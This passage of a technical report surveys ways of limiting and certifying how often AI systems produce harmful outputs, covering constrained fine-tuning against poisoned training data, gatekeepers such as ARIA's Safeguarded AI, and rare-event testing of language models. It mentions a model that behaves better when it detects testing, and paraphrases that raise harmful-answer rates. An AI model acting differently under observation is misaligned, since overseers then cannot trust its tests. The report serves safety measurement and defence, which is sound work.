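where α plays the part of ε. In the main experiments τ is 0.1 and α is 5%, so fine-tuning may make at most 5% of the desired responses more than about 10% less likely.

For training, Entesari and Fazlyab replace the count of violations with a smooth upper bound. One choice is an exponential, with a constant c that sets how steeply it rises:

share of examples with Dᵢ > τ ≤ average of e^(c(Dᵢ − τ))

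The bound holds because the exponential is at least 1 for every violation and positive for everything else. If the right-hand side is at most α, so is the share. Taking logarithms and dividing by c gives the equivalent condition

(1/c) × ln(average of e^(c(Dᵢ − τ))) ≤ (1/c) × ln α

The left-hand side is the *entropic risk*, a very cautious kind of average that gives exponentially more weight to the worst cases. Before fine-tuning starts, every Dᵢ is zero and the bound equals e^(−cτ), so the model passes only if c is at least 30. With c at 30, one example with a damage of 0.5 adds about 163,000 to the sum, which may not exceed 250 for 5,000 examples.

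The experiments use a gentler function, the ramp max(1 + c(Dᵢ − τ), 0), with c = 10. With τ at 0.1, the ramp is simply 10 × Dᵢ, or zero if Dᵢ is negative, and the constraint becomes

average of max(Dᵢ, 0) ≤ 0.005

This limits an average, which the paper argues against, but improvements on some examples can no longer offset damage to others. The limit therefore still implies the chance constraint, because if more than 5% of the examples had damage above 0.1, the average would be above 0.005. It is also the CVaR condition from the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula, with t fixed at −0.1 instead of optimized.

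### The corrected training step

An ordinary training step moves the model's weights in the direction −∇L, which reduces the loss L on the new task fastest. Let G be the average of the ramp minus α, so that the constraint is G ≤ 0. Entesari and Fazlyab use the direction d closest to −∇L that satisfies

∇G · d ≤ −κG

The left-hand side is the rate at which G rises along d, and κ is a positive constant. Well inside the limit, G is negative and the condition leaves room for the ordinary step. At the limit, no step may raise G, and beyond it every step must lower G. The solution has a formula:

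d = −∇L − λ∇G, with λ = max(0, (κG − ∇G · ∇L) / |∇G|²)

Suppose a model has two weights, training on the task would move them in the direction (1, 1), and G rises only with the first weight, so that ∇G = (1, 0). At the limit, λ is 1 and the weights move in the direction (0, 1), which keeps the part of the step that does not affect safety. Control engineers use the same condition, under the name of control barrier functions, to keep a system inside a safe set.

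The guarantee assumes exact values of G and its gradient. In practice each step estimates them from ten safety examples, so the model can still drift over the limit, and Entesari and Fazlyab suggest adding a margin. Each step also takes about twice as long as an ordinary fine-tuning step. On one model, the corrected step led to fewer harmful responses than gradually adjusting λ on two of three tasks, and about as many on the third.

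### What α controls

Entesari and Fazlyab tested the method on sabotaged fine-tuning data. They first trained each model on 5,000 safe responses, then fine-tuned it on a task using data in which half the examples were harmful requests with harmful answers. They then gave the model 700 new harmful requests and measured harm as the share of its responses that a classifier scored above a cutoff. The table gives results for Qwen-3.5-4B on SST-2, which asks whether a text is positive or negative, and on GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

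| | Harmful responses after SST-2 | SST-2 accuracy | Harmful responses after GSM8K | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the poisoned fine-tuning | 35.0% | 94.0% | 35.0% | 17.0% |
| No defence | 54.6% | 97.3% | 63.7% | 63.3% |
| Entesari and Fazlyab's method | 34.0% | 95.7% | 36.0% | 26.7% |

The poisoned data did not make the protected model noticeably more harmful. The protected model lost little accuracy on SST-2, but on GSM8K it missed most of what it could have learned. The two rival defences that kept harm about as low on GSM8K did even worse, with about 14% accuracy.

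However, a model trained with α at 5% still gave harmful responses to 34% of the harmful requests. This can happen because α limits the share of a fixed dataset on which the model has become worse than the reference, so an unsafe model can meet the limit if the reference is also unsafe. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, gave harmful responses to 78.6% of the requests before the poisoned SST-2 training and 77.6% after it, which counts as a success. The initial safety training had raised that model's rate from 55.3% to 78.6%.

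A developer cannot use α to set the rate of harm either. When Entesari and Fazlyab varied α, the permitted probability, from 1% to 20% on SST-2, the share of harmful responses stayed between 30% and 32%, with no trend. They take this as a sign that the method is robust.

The constraint also does not always preserve the reference model's safety. When the SST-2 fine-tuning started from a version of Qwen-3.5-4B with stronger safety training, harmful responses rose from 20.4% to 37.8%. The paper suggests that the likelihood of a fixed set of responses does not capture all of the extra safety, and that the new reference needed a smaller τ. None of the paper's tables reports the share of safety examples above τ, which is the only quantity α limits.

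They propose applying the constraint to scores of the model's own responses in future work. That would bring α much closer to the example assistant's limit, though the prompts would still come from a fixed list.

### Sampling: certifying a prompt before answering it

Mohandas (2026), in *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, leaves the model alone and imposes the limit on each prompt as it arrives. The violations here are mainly hallucinations, fluent statements that are false. The system draws responses to the prompt one at a time, and an automatic judge marks each as valid or not. After n draws, the system calculates a margin

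r = √( ln(2 log₂(2n) / β) / (2n) )

If the share of violations so far plus r is at most ε, the system certifies the prompt as *feasible* and returns the next response it draws. If the share minus r is above ε, the prompt is *infeasible* and the system declines to answer, as it also does if it reaches a maximum number of draws without a verdict. The term log₂(2n) widens the margin because the system checks after every draw, and each check is another chance for an unlucky streak to produce a wrong verdict.

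Mohandas contrasts this with the common practice of having a model answer only when it seems confident. If a model is wrong 10% of the time and is equally confident whether right or wrong, 10% of the responses that pass any confidence threshold will still be wrong.

The method limits the query risk instead of an average over prompts, so the limit holds whatever people ask. If the judge is right and the draws are independent, a prompt with a query risk above ε gets a certificate with probability at most β. The chance of a violation on any request is therefore at most the larger of ε and β, even if an attacker wrote the prompt. A developer who wants a 1% limit against attackers must set both ε and β at 1% or less. With β at 5%, someone who resubmits a bad prompt 20 times might get one wrong certificate.

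The drawback is the number of draws required. Suppose ε is 1%, β is 5% and the judge never finds a violation. The system can stop when r falls to 0.01, which takes about 32,300 draws. A developer who fixed the number of draws in advance and used an exact calculation would need 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 5%.

| Limit for the prompt | Draws under Mohandas's bound | Draws in a fixed-size exact test |
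|---|---|---|
| 40% | 17 | 6 |
| 1% | 32,300 | 299 |
| One in a million | 3.7 trillion | 3 million |

Checking after every draw explains only part of the difference. The formula comes from Hoeffding's inequality, whose margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, even when there are no violations. With a single check at the end, the formula would still require about 15,000 draws for a 1% limit. But the exact test also takes too much computation for ordinary traffic. At 299 draws per request, the example assistant would have to generate and judge 3 billion extra responses a day.

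Mohandas's experiments on Llama-3.3-70B used a much looser limit, with ε at 40%, β at 5% and at most 40 draws per prompt. The system certified all the easy questions, after 9.3 draws on average, and half of the medium ones. It rejected all the hard questions, which included some about future events, after 6.1 draws on average. The published formula requires at least 17 draws to certify a prompt at this limit and at least 7 to reject one, so the experiments must have used a different rule. Under the published formula, 40 draws could not certify any limit below about 26%.

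Mohandas also reports no violations among the returned responses and says this follows from the method's construction. It does not, because a certificate at this limit allows violations in up to 40% of responses.

A simpler objection is that the user receives a fresh response, which the judge has not checked. Suppose a prompt has a query risk of 1% and the judge catches 90% of violations. Certifying the prompt and returning a fresh response leaves the risk at 1%. Returning the first response that the judge approves cuts it to about 0.1%, usually after one draw. If a judge is available for every request, filtering responses is safer than certifying prompts and takes less computation.

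Certification makes more sense when the judge is too slow or expensive to use live. A bank could have experts check 299 responses to each of its standard prompts before release, and then let the model answer those prompts without further checks. The certificates would remain valid until the bank changed the model, its instructions or its sampling settings.

### Action: the gatekeeper

With an AI agent, the developer can also intervene after the agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect. A *gatekeeper* is a checker that allows the action only if the estimated probability of a violation is within the limit.

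*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024) describes a research programme that Dalrymple built around this idea at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which has backed it with £59 million. Dalrymple argues that finding no failures in a test gives little evidence about prompts outside the test, and that users combine models in ways no test covers. The programme aimed instead for a guarantee across an infinite family of starting conditions.

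Dalrymple's gatekeeper needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to the system's actions. People must be able to read and audit it, because every later guarantee depends on it. The gatekeeper also needs a *specification*, such as an upper limit on the probability that the system injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. In a chance constraint, the world model supplies the probabilities and the specification supplies the condition and ε.

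A *certificate* then proves that the system meets the specification within the world model. An untrusted AI can search for the proof because a small, trusted program can check it. If the check fails, the system switches to a backup policy that performs worse but has stronger guarantees, much like the backup controller in model predictive control.

### A gatekeeper for the grid

Electricity grids were among the first applications Dalrymple suggested, and ARIA funded a project on them called SAGEflex. According to the University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* page, it ran from February 2025 to May 2026 and studied how to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries. Central dispatch would need too much computing and communication, so the researchers used multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which many AI controllers learn by trial and error to work together. In the University of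 Oxford's *SAGEflex project to address lack of rigorous AI safeguarding*, project leader Thomas Morstyn said that missing safeguards were the fundamental obstacle to industry adoption.

PSAL Oxford's *ARIA SAGEflex* page lists a training method as one of its two main results. *GradMAP* (Zhou, Zeng and Morstyn, 2026) simulated 1,000 homes on a standard test network, each with a battery, a heat pump or a small generator. A separate neural network controls each device using only eight local inputs, such as the price, the time and the voltage, and the devices do not communicate.

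During training, a full model of alternating-current power flow calculates every voltage on the network and how each would change if a device used slightly more or less power. Training uses these sensitivities to adjust the controllers directly. Voltages must stay within 5% of their nominal value, and, as in Safe RLHF, a penalty weight rises in response to average violations.

On one test day, controllers that ignored the network pushed a voltage 3.62 percentage points past the limit. With the penalty, the worst excess fell to 0.95 points, and the day's cost rose from $4,452 to $4,724. Training took 15 minutes on one graphics processor. The penalty reduced violations but didn't guarantee a limit on their probability, so a grid operator who needed at most a 1% chance of any excess voltage could not tell from these results whether the controllers complied.

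A gatekeeper could in principle run the same power-flow model on all 1,000 proposed actions and reject any combination that breaks the limit. But GradMAP is designed to avoid communication, so no part of the system has all the actions before they take effect. A checker in a single home would have data on only one device and one voltage, so it would have to rely on assumptions about what the neighbours were doing.

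### ARIA's change of direction

ARIA did not take this line of work further. Dalrymple explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that the programme had stopped selecting a team for its £18 million machine-learning strand because general AI models were improving so quickly that they would probably soon have the necessary skills. Ammann's revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), moved that money to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann also judged that timely international agreement to deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers had become less likely.

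According to the current page for ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical systems such as grids, though existing projects could finish. It has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. ARIA had hoped that developers might not make dangerous AI openly available, which would have left room for gatekeepers as the safer way to offer it. ARIA says that progress has proved this hope wrong.

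ARIA changed course before anyone had built a gatekeeper for a working grid, so none of this shows that gatekeepers fail technically. The move to cybersecurity does suggest that proofs are easiest for software. A programming language can have exact rules, so most of the world model already exists, and a proof can cover every input instead of all but a permitted share. Ammann notes that people then have to concentrate on auditing the specifications and assumptions, because the proof doesn't check them.

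### When nobody knows which world model is right

A proof within a world model is no help if the model is wrong. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by keeping many candidate models, called theories. Each theory starts with a prior probability, and Bayes' rule raises or lowers it as data arrive. Each theory also gives a probability of harm for any proposed action, and the gatekeeper uses the highest of these among the theories that are still plausible.

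Suppose the operator of the example line does not know whether the standard deviation of the forecast error is 5, 10 or 15 MW, and the data so far give these theories probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%.

| Theory | Current probability | Chance of an overload |
|---|---|---|
| 5 MW | 60% | 0.003% |
| 10 MW | 35% | 2.3% |
| 15 MW | 5% | 9.1% |

The weighted average is 1.3%, so an operator with a 5% limit would accept the schedule. A cautious gatekeeper that still considers 15 MW plausible would use 9.1% and reject it.

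The guarantee depends on how the gatekeeper decides what is plausible. Bengio and colleagues rank the theories from most to least probable. They keep a theory if its probability is at least a fraction a of the combined probability of that theory and all those above it. They prove that if

a < β × prior probability of the true theory

then, with probability at least 1 − β, the true theory stays on the list forever. The highest figure on the list is then never below the true probability of harm, for any action at any time.

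The proof uses the fact that evidence rarely makes the true theory much less probable. One divided by the true theory's probability never rises on average, so it behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. Similarly, the true theory has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior probability.

Unlike the scenario theorems, the result does not require independent data or a fixed distribution. For independent data, Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler version, in which the gatekeeper uses the theory with the highest product of current probability and predicted harm. This version works once there is enough data, but the theorem gives no figure for how much is enough.

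The drawback is that the gatekeeper has to be more cautious. If the three theories about the line had equal priors and β were 5%, a would have to be below 1.7%, and the gatekeeper would keep the 15 MW theory. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a would have to be below about 1 in 20,000, so the gatekeeper would have to keep very unlikely theories.

Bengio and colleagues tested a case of that size, in which an agent repeatedly chose among ten options with uncertain rewards. A reward above a certain level caused an explosion that ended the game. When a was close to 0, the gatekeeper blocked almost everything, so the agent rarely caused an explosion but earned little. When a was close to 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. Values in between did about as well as the plain weighted average, which has no such guarantee.

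The probability of harm permitted per action also mattered. With a limit of 10%, even a gatekeeper that used the true theory allowed many explosions, because an agent that takes 25 actions with a 10% risk each has a 93% chance of causing at least one explosion.

All of this assumes that the true theory is on the initial list. If the list for the example line had stopped at 10 MW, the gatekeeper would never have reported more than 2.3%, even in a stormy month. A larger list is more likely to include the true theory, but it makes the gatekeeper more cautious and the calculation harder. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio hopes that neural networks can approximate the calculation, and argues that safety would then improve with more computing power. But the agent might learn to find actions that the approximation wrongly rates as safe.

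### Why grid actions are easier to check than text

For a home battery, the proposed action is one number, the power it will draw or supply. Known equations turn 1,000 such numbers into voltages, and the specification is a range of allowed voltages. This problem fits Dalrymple's criteria for early applications because scientists already understand it, can measure it and can predict it in principle. A world model made of known equations can still leave something out, as the Spanish grid operator's did before the 2025 blackout.

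The harm a language model's answer causes depends on what the reader does with it. An explanation of which cleaning products release toxic gas when mixed helps most readers avoid an accident, but it might help someone make the gas on purpose. To estimate the probability of harm, a gatekeeper would have to predict who is asking, what they will do and whether they would have found the answer elsewhere. No equation predicts these things, and the developer rarely learns what happened afterwards, so it has little data to rule out bad theories.

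Entesari and Fazlyab avoid needing a world model by defining a violation as a fall in the likelihood of a fixed response, and Mohandas avoids it by asking a judge whether a response is valid. Both conditions are easy to compute, but the usefulness of limiting either one depends on how closely it is connected to harm.

The specification is also harder to write for text. Bengio and colleagues suggest that an AI could learn to interpret a rule written in ordinary language by assigning probabilities to several possible readings. With their bound, the gatekeeper would apply the strictest plausible reading. That could work for "do not reveal this customer's address", but some plausible reading of "do no harm" forbids almost any medical or legal advice, so the assistant would refuse much of what people need.

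Many of an agent's actions, like the battery's, have effects that follow known rules, which makes them easier to check than a paragraph. When an agent pays a bill, a gatekeeper can calculate the new balance, and when it deletes a file, the gatekeeper can use the operating system's rules to determine what is lost. If the agent then emails a customer to explain what it did, the gatekeeper must again judge text.

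## Certifying the limit by testing

However a developer imposes a limit, someone has to check that the finished system meets it. The obvious way is to test the system on random inputs and count the violations. For a limit of one in a million, this takes millions of tests. Researchers have looked for ways to estimate how often rare failures occur from far fewer tests, but most of these estimates lack the guarantee that a certificate needs.

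### How many tests a limit takes

Suppose a developer draws n prompts at random from the prompt distribution, collects one response to each and has a judge check them all. If the violation probability were exactly ε, every response would pass with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ. An assistant that breaks the limit should have at most a β chance of passing, so the developer needs

(1 − ε)ⁿ ≤ β

For small ε, the left-hand side is very nearly e^(−εn), and taking logarithms gives

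n ≥ ln(1/β) / ε

At 95% confidence, β is 0.05 and ln(1/β) is 3.0, so the developer needs about 3/ε tests without a violation. For the example assistant's limit of one in a million, that is 3 million tests, or about seven hours of traffic.

A good assistant can easily fail this test. One with half the permitted violation rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 3 million tests without a violation. To have a 95% chance, its rate would have to be 58 times below the limit. The developer can instead allow a few violations and run more tests. The usual formula for this is the Clopper–Pearson interval, which Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, apply to harmful responses. If x of the n tests are violations, the upper end of the interval is the p that solves

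Σ C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = α/2, summed over k from 0 to x

The lower end solves the same equation with the sum running from x to n. Here α is the largest probability that the interval misses the true rate, split equally between the two ends. For example, ten violations in 10,000 tests give a 95% interval from 0.048% to 0.18%. A developer who needs only an upper limit can use α in place of α/2. With no violations, this lowers the limit from 3.7/n to 3/n.

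| Violations allowed | Tests needed for one in a million at 95% confidence | Chance that an assistant at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 million | 22% |
| 3 | 7.8 million | 46% |
| 10 | 17.0 million | 77% |
| 30 | 40.7 million | 98% |

A service that produces 40 million responses in four days can generate that many for a test, but judging them is harder. At three minutes each, people would need 150,000 hours to check even 3 million, so an automatic judge has to judge most of the responses, and its errors affect the certificate.

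The confidence level also assumes that the developer runs the test once. An assistant that only just breaks the limit has a 5% chance of passing each test. A developer who keeps making small changes and retesting has about an even chance of certifying such an assistant within 14 attempts.

### Why testing could not certify flight software

Two papers from 1993 argue that testing cannot certify the most critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. It would fail on average once in 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, but testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

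Software engineers had hoped to save time with *reliability growth models*, which use the failures found so far to predict how reliable a program will be after each fix. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to a program from an earlier experiment, in which each fix cut the failure rate by about three quarters on average. At ten inputs a second, the flight-control limit allows about 3 failures per quadrillion (10¹⁵) inputs. The model predicted that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach that limit, and that the last one alone would take 340,000 years to appear.

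Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, show the same diminishing returns in test data from a command-and-control system. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the expected time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Engineers find and remove the bugs that cause frequent failures first, so later bugs take longer to find and fixing them improves reliability less. A fix can also introduce a new bug, and there is no limit on how much worse that could make the program. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that nobody has a way to validate ultra-high reliability in complex software, even by combining test results with other evidence. IEC 61508, the international safety standard for electronic control systems, recommends probabilistic testing but comes with a similar warning, according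 to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that receives inputs rarely but can process test inputs quickly. If such a system gets one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the first failure should appear after 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. The example assistant is in a similar position, because its limit applies to each response and a developer can run millions of tests in parallel.

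But the assistant is testable mainly because its limit is loose. A limit of one violation per million responses still allows ten a day. If a regulator allowed the whole service only one violation in ten years, the developer would need about 110 billion tests without a violation, or 30 years of traffic. The same factor of three applies to any system, so showing with 95% confidence that failures happen at most once in ten years on average takes 30 years of observation without a failure. Testing can therefore certify a limit on violations that society can tolerate every day, but not a limit on catastrophes.

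Littlewood and Strigini also point out that software fails on particular combinations of inputs, not at high levels of some stress, so passing a hard test does not guarantee passing an easier one. An assistant that refuses a disguised request may still comply with a plain one.

### Importance sampling

If failures are too rare to turn up by chance, a tester can make them more common and correct for it afterwards. This is *importance sampling*. The tester draws ξ from a different distribution, q, under which violations are frequent, and weights each violation by how much less likely it is under the true distribution, p:

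P(violation) = average over draws from q of (p(ξ)/q(ξ) if ξ causes a violation, and 0 otherwise)

Suppose the forecast flow on the example line is 52.5 MW. An overload then requires an error above 47.5 MW, or 4.75 standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in a million. An engineer can instead draw errors from a normal curve centred on 47.5 MW, so that half of them cause an overload. An error of 47.5 MW gets a weight of 1 in 79,000, and an error of 60 MW gets 1 in 30 million. The average weight over all draws, counting zero for those without an overload, is about one in a million. With 1,000 draws, the estimate has a standard error of about 7%. Ordinary sampling would need about 180 million draws to be as accurate.

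Lukashevich, Gorchakov and colleagues (2021), in *Importance Sampling Approach to Chance-Constrained DC Optimal Power Flow*, use this to reduce the number of scenarios in a grid design. A joint limit of 1% implies a limit of at most 1% on each line, so any acceptable schedule must leave at least 23.3 MW of room on the example line, and a smaller error can't overload it. The method therefore draws only scenarios with errors large enough to matter on at least one line or generator. By their formula, a problem with ten controllable generators, a 1% limit and a β of one in a million takes 13,380 ordinary scenarios. If 90% of possible errors are too small to matter, 896 scenarios drawn from the rest are enough.

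Lukashevich and colleagues can identify the dangerous errors in advance because they assume that errors are normally distributed and power flow is linear. People testing a language model need another way to make failures common in their tests.

### Estimating the risk of a single prompt

Angell and colleagues do it by making an unsafe version of the model. They compare the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add a multiple of it while the model is writing. This makes harmful answers more likely. Each harmful response then gets the weight

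P(response | prompt) under the original model / P(response | prompt) under the unsafe version

Suppose the original model agrees to a harmful request once in 100,000 attempts, and half of the answers that follow are harmful. Its query risk is one in 200,000. If the unsafe version agrees half the time, about 250 of its 1,000 responses are harmful, each with a weight of 0.00001/0.5 = 0.00002. The estimate is 250 × 0.00002 / 1,000, or one in 200,000 again.

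The weights are most reliable when the two models are similar, so Angell and colleagues also adjust how strongly they steer the model, how much of the original they mix in and how many tokens they generate before switching back to the original. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and it could estimate a query risk of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 responses. Finding the risks that a greedy test misses therefore takes far fewer responses.

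However, the comparison left out requests for which 10,000 ordinary draws produced no harmful answer. It therefore provides little evidence about accuracy for probabilities near one in a million, where the method would be most useful. An importance-sampling estimate can also be far too low with nothing in the sample to reveal the error. If the original model sometimes gives harmful answers as stories, and the unsafe version almost never writes stories, the sample will probably contain no harmful stories. The estimate is still right on average over many repetitions, but only because a rare repetition includes such a story with a very large weight.

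Rewording mattered as much as repeated sampling. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, with no attempt at a jailbreak. For a request about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, Phi-4's estimated query risk was 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1 in 670 with the riskiest paraphrase. The corresponding estimates for Qwen2.5-7B were zero and 14%. The smallest estimates are too low to check by ordinary sampling, but Angell and colleagues confirmed that the riskiest paraphrases quickly produced harmful answers.

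A certificate for one wording therefore says almost nothing about the next. A developer has to sample wordings too, and this can work. Angell and colleagues measured query risks on 30% of the paraphrases and used them to predict the highest risk among the other 70%, with

P(at least one of n prompts has a query risk above τ) = 1 − P(query risk ≤ τ)ⁿ

The predictions were accurate. If one wording in a thousand has a query risk above 10%, for instance, someone who tries 1,000 wordings has a 63% chance of finding at least one. But the formula doesn't apply to attackers, because it assumes that people choose wordings at random from the distribution the developer tested.

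### When failures cluster on a few inputs

*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) applies importance sampling to the inputs instead of the responses. "Five nines" is 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000. Estimating that failure rate to within about 10% by ordinary sampling takes 10 million tests.

They generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school math problems by changing names and numbers, had each model answer each version several times, and took the majority answer. The failures clustered around certain values. On one problem, 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, came from versions that included the fraction 2/7. In one example, it calculated two sevenths of 84 as 12, when the answer is 24. Their method starts with uniformly random versions, makes the values that appear in the failures more common in the next round,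 and repeats this ten times. It then weights the failures as before.

In the best case, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, this took 156 times fewer tests than uniform sampling. The next-best combination of model and problem took 17 times fewer, and some took almost as many as uniform sampling. Encouragingly, the reduction was largest where failures were rare and clustered. The method also showed that two models with over 99.9% accuracy on the same problem had failure rates of 0.025% and 0.061%, a difference that an ordinary benchmark would miss.

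None of this transfers directly to harmful answers. A math problem has a correct answer and a short list of blanks to fill in, so a program can check each response perfectly and learn which values cause wrong answers. Nobody has such a list for everything people ask an assistant. Kim and colleagues also had to fall back on the Clopper–Pearson bound when they found no failures for a model in a million tests, which put the upper limit on its failure rate at 5.3 per million with 99% confidence.

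### Reaching a rare event in stages

Engineers who study whether buildings and bridges will collapse have the same difficulty, and often use *subset simulation*, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001. It reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones:

1. Draw 1,000 random inputs and rank them by severity.
2. Keep the worst 100, and note the severity of the mildest of these as a threshold.
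3. Make small random changes to the 100, accepting a change only if the result is still above the threshold, until there are 1,000 inputs again.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the inputs are failures.

Each repetition moves into the worst tenth of the previous group, so after m − 1 thresholds the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ 0.1ᵐ⁻¹ × share of failures in the last group

On the example line with a forecast of 52.5 MW, the thresholds would be about 65, 76, 83, 90 and 95 MW. About a tenth of the last group would exceed 100 MW, so the estimated probability of exceeding 100 MW would be 0.1⁵ × 0.1, or one in a million. This estimate would take about 5,500 simulations.

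Eshra and colleagues adapted this for language models as RareTrap. It needs only a model's responses, so it also works on commercial models. Random changes are easy to make to a flow but not to a text. RareTrap therefore starts from 200 random numbers and turns them into a string of 40 tokens, using a fixed formula based on a small open model's vocabulary. A small change to the numbers changes some of the tokens. RareTrap measures severity by the response's length or repetitiveness.

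They estimated that GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting had a 1.3% chance of running past 20,000 tokens, usually because hidden reasoning used up the allowance. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at a high setting, the chance was about 1 in 3,000, which took 3,700 responses to estimate. The method's results agreed with ordinary sampling in four cases where they could compare the two.

These figures depend heavily on how the artificial prompts were made. One Nemotron model from Nvidia produced more than 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts built from its own vocabulary, but on only 0.9% of prompts built from another model's vocabulary. Eshra and colleagues therefore present the figures as a way to compare models under the same conditions.

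Subset simulation also needs a graded measure of severity, such as length, so that near misses can guide the search. A judge that answers only yes or no does not provide one. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a similar method with an explicit score. The ideal score for an unfinished response would be the probability that it will end up harmful. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this probability is the query risk, so anyone who could calculate it would not need the method. Training a model to predict it is also difficult, since a query risk of one in a million yields one harmful example per million responses.

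A rough score can still help. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many responses at once with the original model and regularly move computing power to the unfinished ones that score as most likely to turn harmful. They report more efficient and reliable estimates than with ordinary sampling, and the method needs no extra training.

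### Forecasting beyond the test

A developer can also extrapolate from the riskiest prompts in a small test to the riskiest in a large deployment. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure the query risk R of each test prompt and convert it to a score:

s = −ln(−ln R)

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, suggests that for many distributions the highest scores follow a straight line:

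ln(share of prompts with a score above s) ≈ a × s + b

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores. The score that one prompt in n should exceed is then

s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

Suppose 1 in 100 test prompts has a query risk above 1 in 1,000,000, and 1 in 1,000 has a query risk above 1 in 10,000. The line through these two points gives the following forecast.

| Number of prompts | Typical highest query risk | Source |
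|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models. They used tests with 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest query risk among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the misses could be large, since the average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50.

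The forecast was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. An unbiased forecast would be too low half the time, so this one leans towards caution, but an upper limit with 95% confidence can be too low at most 5% of the time. Most of the tests also used the probability of one specific harmful text, which a computer can calculate directly. Only a smaller trial covered the wider range of harmful answers.

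The method assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt. They also did not check any forecast covering more than a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts, while the example assistant needs one covering a ten-thousandfold increase, from 1,000 test prompts to a day's traffic. A developer can at least compare the forecast with real traffic after release.

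### Proving that a limit is broken

Nazeri and colleagues give a lower bound on risk without a confidence level. They treat all possible responses to a prompt as a tree, in which each branch adds a token and has a known probability. If the model begins a response with "Sure" with probability 0.001 and then continues with something harmful with probability 0.01, the query risk is at least 0.00001, whatever happens on the other branches. Adding up the probabilities of reaching each harmful branch found so far gives the lower bound, which holds if the judge is right and nothing written later can make a harmful beginning harmless.

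The tree is far too large to explore fully, so Nazeri and colleagues use the model's internal activity to decide which branches to try first. A poor choice weakens the bound but never invalidates it. For a request to Llama-3.2-3B about the best ways to rob a bank, the search proved a query risk of at least 1.3 in a million at one sampling setting by generating only 1,000 tokens. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found nothing harmful, which showed only that the risk was probably below 10%.

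This proves that the model breaks a limit of one in a million on that prompt. A lower bound cannot prove that a model meets a limit, because the unexplored branches might all be harmful. To prove that the model meets this limit, the search would have to find safe responses with a total probability of at least 99.9999%. Even if the most likely token had a 90% chance at every step, the most likely response of 100 tokens would have a probability of only 0.003%, so the search would have to cover an enormous number of responses.

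The proof also depends on the judge, because a lower bound based on an overly strict judge proves very little about harm. In three of their four experiments, Nazeri and colleagues counted a response as harmful if it contained any of three keywords. One such response warned that hacking a neighbour's Wi-Fi is illegal and then named a common network tool.

### Estimating risk from a model's internals

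All the methods so far depend on running the model and observing its behavior, which is a weakness if the model can detect when it is being tested and behaves better as a result. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* proposes estimating the probability of a catastrophe without finding any input that causes one.

A neural network processes its input in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The proposal starts with a probability distribution over inputs and approximates the resulting distribution of numbers in the first layer, then the second, and so on. A second network, which detects catastrophes, forms the last layers, so the final distribution gives the probability of a catastrophe. The simplest version represents every layer's distribution as a multidimensional normal curve and calculates its mean and spread.

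Suppose a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active on 1% of inputs. If they are independent, the probability is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by sampling. But if all 20 share a cause, the probability could be as high as 1%. An accurate estimate therefore requires modelling the dependence between features correctly, just as ERCOT's estimate of winter outages required modelling the dependence between outages.

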